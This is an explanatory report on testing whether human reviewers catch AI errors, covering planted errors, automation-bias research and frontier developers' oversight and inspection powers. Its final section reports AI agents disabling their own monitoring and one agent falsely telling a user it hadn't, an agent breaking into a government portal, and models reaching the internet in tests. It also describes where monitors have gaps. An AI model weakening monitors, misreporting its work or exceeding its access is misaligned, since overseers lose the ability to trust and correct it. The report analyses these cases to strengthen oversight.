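Planting errors takes less work than finding real ones. The inspector prepares 60 claims for which she knows the right answer, gives each a wrong AI recommendation, and has Tarn Mutual's IT department slip them into the queue over a month, three a day. One is for a camera reported stolen in Lisbon on 9 May, but the receipt shows that the customer bought it on 12 May. The AI's recommendation is to pay. The system has to intercept these claims after review so that nobody receives money or a letter.

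Rahman and Pratt catch 21 of the 60, or 35%. If the inspector repeated the test with 60 similar claims, she would get a somewhat different number. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a share s in a sample of n, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between:

(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With s = 0.35 and n = 60, this gives a range of about 24% to 48%. Tarn Mutual can't reasonably claim that its reviewers catch most errors of this kind. But the inspector can't tell from this test whether they catch a quarter or nearly half. If the company retrains them and they catch 25 next time, the improvement may be luck.

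She should also calculate the two reviewers' catch rates separately. Suppose each received 30 of the planted claims, and Rahman caught 16 while Pratt caught five. Their combined rate is 35%, but Rahman's is about 53% and Pratt's about 17%, so the customer's protection depends largely on which of them reviews the claim.

A reviewer who overturned every recommendation would catch all 60 planted errors, so the test also needs a count of false alarms. With an override rate of 0.3%, Tarn Mutual's reviewers overturn at most about three correct recommendations in every thousand.

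The results from the planted claims don't fit the earlier results, though. If Rahman and Pratt caught 35% of the AI's ordinary errors, they would override about 17 claims a day, but the log shows between three and four. Both figures could be right only if the AI's error rate were below 0.9%, and the independent handlers found 4%. More likely, the planted errors were easier to catch than the real ones, or the reviewers recognised them as planted. A receipt dated after the theft is clearly wrong, whereas the AI's real mistakes may be subtler, such as misreading an exclusion for pre-existing illness. If none of the 60 invented customers had bought a policy before, Rahman may also have noticed that.

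The AI's own mistakes are therefore the best errors to plant. The inspector can start with the 12 that the independent handlers found. Once Tarn Mutual has put things right with those customers, she can change the names and dates and send the claims through again. She should plant few errors compared with the 48 that occur naturally each day, because people search differently when there is more to find.

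The EDPS and the Dutch data protection authority suggest tests like this but don't require them. Such a test is uncomfortable for a company because it may produce a written record that the company's reviewers miss two errors in three.

### Projected threats at airports

Airports have used planted errors for decades. Staff who screen cabin bags may look at thousands of X-ray images without seeing a bomb, so their ordinary results provide almost no evidence of whether they would notice one. Threat image projection is software that occasionally overlays a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb on the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, a message explains that the threat was fictional, and the screener checks the real bag as usual. If the screener doesn't press it, a message says that they missed a fictional threat.

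Projected threats have provided information that ordinary records could not. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) examined four months of these results and found that screeners detected fewer threats on long shifts with many bags per minute, with the decline beginning in the first ten minutes. Employers can respond by rotating staff more often at busy times. Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter (2007) used projected threats to check whether computer-based training worked on the job. Screeners got better at detecting objects from the training and also ones they hadn't practised on.

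The method works less well for grading individuals. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) concluded that employers need a large, representative library of images and combined results from a long period before judging one screener. Some threats are much harder to see than others, depending on the object's angle and the clutter in the bag, so a screener who happens to get the difficult ones will look worse. The same caution applies to Pratt's five out of 30, unless the inspector made sure that Pratt's claims were about as hard as Rahman's.

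Running the system takes effort too. The United States switched it off after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for fear that fictional bombs would cause delays and panic, and later brought it back. In 2016 the GAO found that the Transportation Security Administration, which runs US airport screening, didn't have complete results from its airports. If a company plants errors but loses half the results, it learns little, especially if the missing results are the bad ones.

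Projected images also test only one step of the screening. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the officer who then searched him missed the fake bomb taped to his back. A projected X-ray image could not have exposed that failure. The equivalent at Tarn Mutual would be a colleague paying a claim that Rahman had correctly overturned. The inspector should follow some of the 21 planted errors that the reviewers caught and see what would have happened to the customer.

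### Reviewers who know they are being watched

People work differently under observation. Srigley and colleagues (2014) used electronic sensors in a Canadian hospital to count how often staff used soap and hand-gel dispensers. Staff used dispensers within sight of a hygiene auditor about three times as often as those out of sight. The auditors' records were accurate, but they covered a period when staff were cleaning their hands more than usual.

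Advance warning can invalidate a test. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2006 that officials at San Francisco's airport had compromised undercover tests for about nine months by following the testers on surveillance cameras and passing their descriptions to the checkpoints. Screeners who knew what a tester looked like could do well even if they were bad at finding weapons.

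At Tarn Mutual, the inspector can look for this effect in the log. Suppose reviews lasted 19 seconds on average in the three months before she announced her visit, and 71 seconds in the week she was there. The earlier figure better reflects what customers get. At 71 seconds per claim, two reviewers can finish only about 710 claims a day, so either the other 490 were piling up each day that week, someone else was helping, or the log is wrong.

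The simplest protection is to rely on records from before the company knew about the inspection. For planted errors, the inspector can tell the reviewers that test cases will appear during the year, without saying when or how many. This is fairer than deceiving them, and if it makes them read every claim more carefully, customers benefit. But the score then measures how well reviewers work when they expect to be tested, so Tarn Mutual can't keep quoting it if the company stops planting errors after the inspector leaves.

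Someone other than the reviewers' manager should hold the list of planted claims. A manager whose bonus depends on the result has a reason to give reviewers a hint, and a remark as short as "Watch out for cameras this week" would be enough to spoil the test.

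## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Tarn Mutual's fictional reviewers caught 35% of the planted errors, and people in a real experiment did about as well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to write small programs with an AI coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks missed. Participants knew that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, but they fixed the mistake in only 28 of 71 such tasks (39%).

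In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed a mistake, they rated their confidence in the program at four or five out of five. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the mistakes, while the six beginners fixed 17%. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely delegated.

A recent failure may have kept participants alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. These samples are small, and over the whole experiment participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. If the pattern is real, reviewers will get worse at catching an AI's errors as those errors become rarer.

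People who check web-browsing agents also have trouble catching errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave 12 employees of a large technology company an agent that displays its plan, its steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers later designed a screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the screen helped them find errors faster, but their judgements were hardly more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The test may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy.

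*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing finished output, so they need to supervise the work as it happens. A reviewer could then stop a payment before it leaves the bank. But participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's study often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process had seemed reasonable, so seeing more of the process can give people false confidence.

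### Wrong suggestions in medicine

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, gives the results:

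| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in a clinic, because real products make far fewer errors and no patient depended on the answers. The effect may not be specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, doctors did about as badly when they believed the same wrong advice came from a human expert.

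In a later study, ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors, but a maker of nodule-marking software should worry most about readers overlooking what the AI misses.

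Yet AI has improved breast screening overall. A Swedish trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, and reduced the reading work by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which would include those the readers had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, AI raised the share in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40% to 55%.

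These trials don't contradict the experiments, because people and AI can perform well together even when the people oversee the AI poorly, as in the nodule software example. A hospital therefore couldn't cite the Swedish result as proof that its radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

The benefit also depends on the task. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, and half the physicians used GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can quickly check a marked spot on an image, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial didn't test this explanation. If it is right, human review will add least when the AI reaches a complex conclusion, and companies are also likely to promise human review in those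 cases.

### Professionals at their own work

Many experiments on automation bias use people who have little reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did realistic versions of their own work, as they did in all four studies that didn't find it. Training may also matter outside medicine. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, versus 9.0% for the general public, though they seemed no more willing to accept correct advice.

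A trial in real clinics also found no sign that doctors copied a language model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't, and a classifier could barely distinguish the two sets. This is reassuring about copying, but the result would have been the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

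Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched from their initial answer to the AI's only 67 times, and these changes introduced more mistakes (38) than they corrected (29). The 38 new mistakes are about 7% of all the assessments, a much lower rate than in the mammogram results, but those count only cases in which the AI's suggestion was wrong.

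### Frequent overrides with little protection

Reviewers who often disagree with an AI can still adopt its bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2023, with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train AI models to predict how well a person would do. Each professional then chose whom to "hire" or lend to from 12 pairs of these people, and earned money according to how one of the chosen people had performed. A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI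 that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

The last group followed the generic AI's advice as readily as the others followed the fair AI's, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. Those using the fair AI showed no such tendency, while the generic AI produced biases against women and Italians.

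The professionals often overrode the AI, so blind obedience does not explain these results. Even when the AI strongly preferred one candidate, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, and Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. An inspector who saw only that reviewers rejected nearly half of the AI's clear recommendations might have concluded that they were independent of it.

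The professionals saw little besides six facts about each stranger and the AI's grades, so a recruiter who has interviewed the candidates might do better. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. They also complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had been right. The research centre's longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends monitoring the decisions made after human review, instead of testing only the AI for bias.

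### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who is good at the job today may get worse after relying on AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after, according to Sánchez.

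The AI may not have caused the fall, because the patients or the season could have differed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution for reasons like these in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A Norwegian trial has since found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. That final rate was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients.

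The Norwegian study is larger and was planned in advance, so it deserves more weight. It doesn't settle the question, partly because three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. It also did not count polyps under 5 mm. AI helps doctors find many very small polyps, so any lost skill might show up there first. A company can check its own reviewers by occasionally giving them cases without the AI's output and comparing their results from year to year.

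### Ben Green's argument and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies and argued more broadly, from earlier evidence of this kind, that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that requiring oversight then does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When the system hurts someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

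The FDA's exclusion for software whose advice doctors can review also relies on a review that the agency doesn't routinely check.

Green doesn't want agencies to let algorithms decide alone. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. Under his proposal, the public could then examine and approve the plan before the agency adopts the system.

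Better interfaces may help people oversee AI. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. Explanations help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise make people rely on the AI more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when each correction took extra work. A company can cheaply make corrections easier, but Grunde-McLaughlin's redesigned screen shows that a more helpful-looking interface may not improve accuracy.

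The evidence for training is mixed. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI still reasoned worse when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington hiring experiment in which people mirrored the AI's bias. That bias fell by 13% when they first took a test of their own unconscious bias. Feedback on a reviewer's own mistakes looks more promising. Dissanayake's participants caught 28% of hidden mistakes in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first programs had done, though some of that gain may have come from practice.

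These experiments provide little direct support for workload limits. Time pressure didn't make the pathologists follow wrong advice more often, though their errors seemed to get larger. Dissanayake's participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. An insurer therefore can't determine from these experiments whether four minutes per claim is much better than two.

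The reply closest to Green's own view is that organisations should prove their oversight works before relying on it. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the EU's AI Act should require such tests. It cites successes, including British child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, but also reports the writers' own experiment, in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. Because oversight works in some settings and fails in others, a regulator has to test the particular arrangement. Device makers already test their products with users before sale, and a lender could similarly test its officers on old applications with known outcomes, including plenty that the software got wrong.

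Green's argument is weaker where a reviewer can find out something new. In most of these experiments, people get roughly the same information as the AI and have to judge it better than the AI does. Daan Visser's credit officer needs to phone him and learn about his broken leg, but she doesn't need to be better than the software at predicting defaults. The experiments provide little evidence of how often such calls improve decisions.

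The results of a test before launch can also go out of date. In a 2018 study cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. An agency that had measured the tool's effect in the first few months would have been wrong about how judges used it later.

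### Financial regulators' doubts

Some financial regulators have also lost confidence in checking outputs one by one. In February 2026, industry participants told the Bank of England that generative and agentic AI was straining traditional controls, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*. These firms would save money if they needed fewer reviewers, so their view alone isn't strong evidence.

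In May, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board similarly warned that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, Alexander reported. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before AI.

This fits the experimental evidence well. An executive who answers for all the car-loan bank's AI-assisted lending has a reason to add protections that work even when a loan officer misses an error. She could cap the amount the agent may lend, have separate software compare each application with the payslips, and track which loans go bad. She could also drop a review step that catches nothing and spend the money elsewhere.

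But an accountable executive can't replace the reviewer everywhere. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a Dutch lender that relies on human involvement needs someone who considers the applicant's own circumstances, and an executive who oversees 10,000 loans doesn't do that. Accountability also works slowly. If the bank wrongly refuses Visser a loan, he may have lost a season's work by the time the executive notices a pattern of errors.

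### Conditions an inspector can check

An inspector can't see how carefully a reviewer is thinking, but she can examine the conditions in which the reviewer works:

| Working condition | What to examine |
|---|---|
| Reviewers can do the task without AI | Their results on cases with the AI's output hidden |
| They judge the case before seeing the AI's answer | The order of the screens, and a log of both answers |
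| Disagreeing takes no more effort than agreeing | The clicks, written reasons and approvals each one requires |
| They have enough time | Timed trial reviews, staffing and daily targets |
| They can learn facts that the AI lacks | Access to documents, and records of contact with the people affected |
| They find out about their mistakes | Whether each reviewer sees the errors they missed |

The second and third conditions have the most direct experimental support. They are also among the easiest to check, because the inspector can sit at a reviewer's desk and try both to reject a recommendation and to correct one. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's oversight rules into questions for companies, including whether reviewers can fix a misread CV or change a ranking outside a few predefined exceptions. A recruiter who can only accept or reject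 the whole list may accept one she knows is partly wrong.

Reviewers' time and skill also matter, but none of these experiments establishes a minimum that would suit every job. A company could also meet all six conditions and still have reviewers who miss most errors, so the inspector needs to test them with planted errors to find out how many they catch.

A supervisor should give little weight to how confident reviewers are, since Dissanayake's participants were nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Their answers about how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Sixteen people caught one hidden mistake and missed another, and on average they said they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they caught it. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may be less candid than these participants.

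Software that tracks keyboard activity could mislead her. Participants who dealt with the hidden mistake spent 62% of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading, compared with 43% for those who missed it. If Tarn Mutual ranked its reviewers by keystrokes, it might reprimand someone who typed less because they were checking the claims.

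## What frontier AI developers say about human oversight and who can check it

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, make claims about human oversight by their own staff and by their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, have published enough about their operations to show what some of these claims mean in practice.

### People supervise AI that does research

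Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The figure had been below 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains the scale behind the estimate. At the second-highest level, the AI does most of a task from a broad instruction and people only supervise. Anthropic found no work at the highest level, where the AI works without people.

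The scale's definition of the level therefore includes human supervision. The 26% measures how much of the work Claude did, and it would be the same however much the supervisors read. To produce the ratings, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude research how they were done, and had a separate Claude model rate the AI's part in them.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how well they oversee their AI agents' actions, and gives the company's own figures. One monitoring system checks an agent's actions before they take effect. In August, it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, or over 20,000. A second system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. Around 50 of these, the highest-priority ones, go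 to a person.

People in this process read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and software selects which ones. That may be a sensible use of their time, but they read only the first 50, so nobody in this process will see a serious case that the software ranks 51st.

The employees who set the agents to work also supervise them, and they are short of time too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these figures, which in effect test its own capacity for oversight and show that staff can't be reading everything.

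Code review is under the same pressure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, while "directing and reviewing" instead of typing. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot's website. That makes it a useful extra check, but people or other tools still have to catch the remaining two-thirds.

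Anthropic also reports that its staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often for a year. It treats this as evidence that Claude's code works. That is plausible, since Claude got much better over the same period. But the figure is a kind of override rate and has the same weakness as Tarn Mutual's 0.3%, because it would also fall if busy engineers stopped checking Claude's work.

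### People approve releases

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group reviews a powerful new model and its safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide whether to release the model, and a committee of the board oversees them. Other developers have similar arrangements.

Developers' claims about human oversight of model releases are the easiest to check. Each release decision should leave a recommendation, the evidence behind it, and a dated approval by someone senior. A company releases only a few major models a year, so an inspector could read all of these records in a week. She could also look for a release that the safety group delayed or changed, just as a bank examiner would ask what happened the last time a validator objected.

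The approval step has failed before. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. An inspector who compared the board's approvals with a list of places where the model was running could have found the lapse within weeks, but it took about two years to become public.

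### People can stop agents

Stopping an agent is useful only if it happens in time. OpenAI describes a monitor that follows everything an agent does in a session, looks for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction, and can pause the session and alert the user. Such a monitor supports a human-on-the-loop claim because it gives a person a warning and a chance to intervene.

OpenAI's technical instructions for businesses that build on its models are more cautious. *Misalignment monitoring* divides customers' requests into three groups, based on which software interface they use and how that interface keeps track of a conversation. OpenAI monitors the first group and can block further action. It also monitors the second group and can send alerts, but doesn't automatically stop the conversation. This system doesn't monitor the third group, although other safety checks apply.

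Even in the first group, the monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor detects a problem. OpenAI warns that stopping a request doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the car-loan bank's agent pays $40,000 on a forged application, an alert ten seconds later might prevent the next payment but wouldn't reverse the first. The claim "people can stop our agents" could therefore be true in all three groups, even though customers would have very different levels of protection in each.

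### Customers keep a human in the decision

OpenAI tells these customers to keep using their own safeguards, "including human approval for consequential actions". This is sound advice, but it isn't evidence that customers follow it. Device makers similarly write in manuals that the doctor should examine the whole scan.

A developer can also claim human oversight on its customers' behalf. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision in military targeting. The Next Web reported that he also didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, during the war that began in February. Newsweek later reported that about 120 children were killed. Palantir, whose targeting system reportedly ran Claude at the time, has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

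Amodei may be right that a person approved every target, but he doesn't know whether his company's model was involved in a particular strike, so he can't know how carefully anyone reviewed it. The evidence of who approved the target, what they saw and how long they took would be in military records. The inspectors discussed below have no access to those records, so the public depends on what the armed forces, military investigators and legislators choose to release.

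### How the failures of 2026 came to light

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI reported two recent cases in which its agents, during internal coding work, weakened the systems that monitor them. In the first, on 3 October, an agent doing a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. In the second, discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new setting removed its connection to the monitor and then told the user that it hadn't. Both agents had considered whether to leave the safeguards in place but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought this might be "benign" persistence with a task but had no satisfying explanation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not rate the cases among its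 most severe.

The public learned of these cases because OpenAI published them, about two weeks after it found the second. An outside inspector could hardly have disclosed them much sooner, but would be more useful for finding out whether there were other cases. An agent that switches off an alert also removes some of the evidence that it did so, and one of these agents gave a false answer when it reported on its work. A company that relies on its monitors to count such failures will therefore undercount them.

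The Medicare case took far longer to emerge. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November give the dates, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out:

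| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The first delay occurred because OpenAI didn't notice the breach until it went back over billions of agent runs. An inspector picking runs at random would almost certainly have missed it, but she could have asked in June how, and how soon, the company would know if an agent broke into someone else's system. Services Australia might also have found the intrusion in its own records.

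OpenAI's security team knew about the breach for the next 29 days, while the Australian government was unaware of it. OpenAI then sent its message to an inbox for public tips, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach. An inspector with the right to read the security team's incident log could have learned of the breach on the day the team recorded it, which makes this the strongest case in 2026 for giving an outsider continuous access.

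Anthropic also searched about 481 million old transcripts and found failures in four cybersecurity tests, in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). The same outside partner had built all four tests. An inspector who examined one of them before it ran might have found the fault with much less reading.

In August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an agent had used fake identities during a test, but didn't name the agent. A researcher at the non-profit CivAI thought it was Anthropic's, and Anthropic said it was working with the institute to get more details, according to the news agency AAP. Government testers can evidently find things that a developer hasn't announced, at least in tests that they run or can see.

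### Who has the power to check

No public authority has the powers over a frontier developer that the OCC has over a national bank. The position in December 2026 is roughly this:

| Who checks | Records | Questioning staff | Entering premises | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can demand them, along with access to the model | No express power over model developers | No express power for models | Can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
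| California, under SB 53 | Receives reports; the attorney general can subpoena more | By subpoena | No | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, under the RAISE Act | Will receive reports; the attorney general can subpoena more | By subpoena | No | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| UK and US government testing institutes | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | Operating |
| Reviewers invited by developers | As the developer allows | As the developer allows | As the developer allows | Under way at several developers |

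The Commission's powers come from the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models, which is separate from the postponed duties for high-risk uses. Its AI Office can require a developer to hand over documents and can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can order the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and supplying misleading information is enough to incur a fine.

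A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories promise to assess risks including loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They also promise to report serious incidents to the AI Office, usually within days.

The Act is less suited to claims about a developer's own research. Its duties mainly apply to models that companies put on the EU market, and a model that staff use only internally may fall outside them. The agent in the Medicare case was internal. The Commission could still ask about it in connection with a model on sale, but the developer might contest the request.

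California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes certain large-scale harm by a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", but the law doesn't define "meaningful".

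Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, so the Medicare breach probably wouldn't have qualified. The October cases come closer, because the law also covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to undermine monitoring. But the behaviour must show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer makes the first judgement about that, so a company that considers an incident benign has a reason not to report it.

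New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to resemble SB 53 more closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The Act also creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises and examines the state's banks and insurers. But the Act does not give the office a bank examiner's routine access to a developer's files and staff.

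In both states, the attorney general enforces the law and can demand documents and testimony without waiting for a company to admit a violation, but will usually have no reason to do so without information from inside the company. SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety risks who report a serious danger to the authorities. The Microsoft case suggests that this protection may matter as much as the reporting duties.

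The UK government's AI testing institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, employ people who can test a frontier model, but both institutes rely on developers' cooperation for access. Australia also has an institute, and its government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Reviewers whom the developers invite

The people with the deepest access so far have no legal powers. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work with access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings before publication, according to EconoTimes'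 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these reviewers work inside the company, where they can watch a model being developed, follow the decisions about its release and speak directly to employees. No public authority does these things at a frontier developer. The consultancy Accenture will provide a second team, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they report, and no settled way to pay them.

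METR's earlier reviews show how much outside review depends on the developer's consent. In a 2025 review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions behind its argument, and received answers it couldn't publish. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that the company had removed from the public version of another report. METR tries to indicate where its conclusions rest on evidence that readers can't see.

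For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to information about how they used and monitored AI internally. This let METR compare four developers, which a team inside one company can't do. But METR would need the underlying logs to find out whether people acted on the monitors' alerts.

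Amodei has compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

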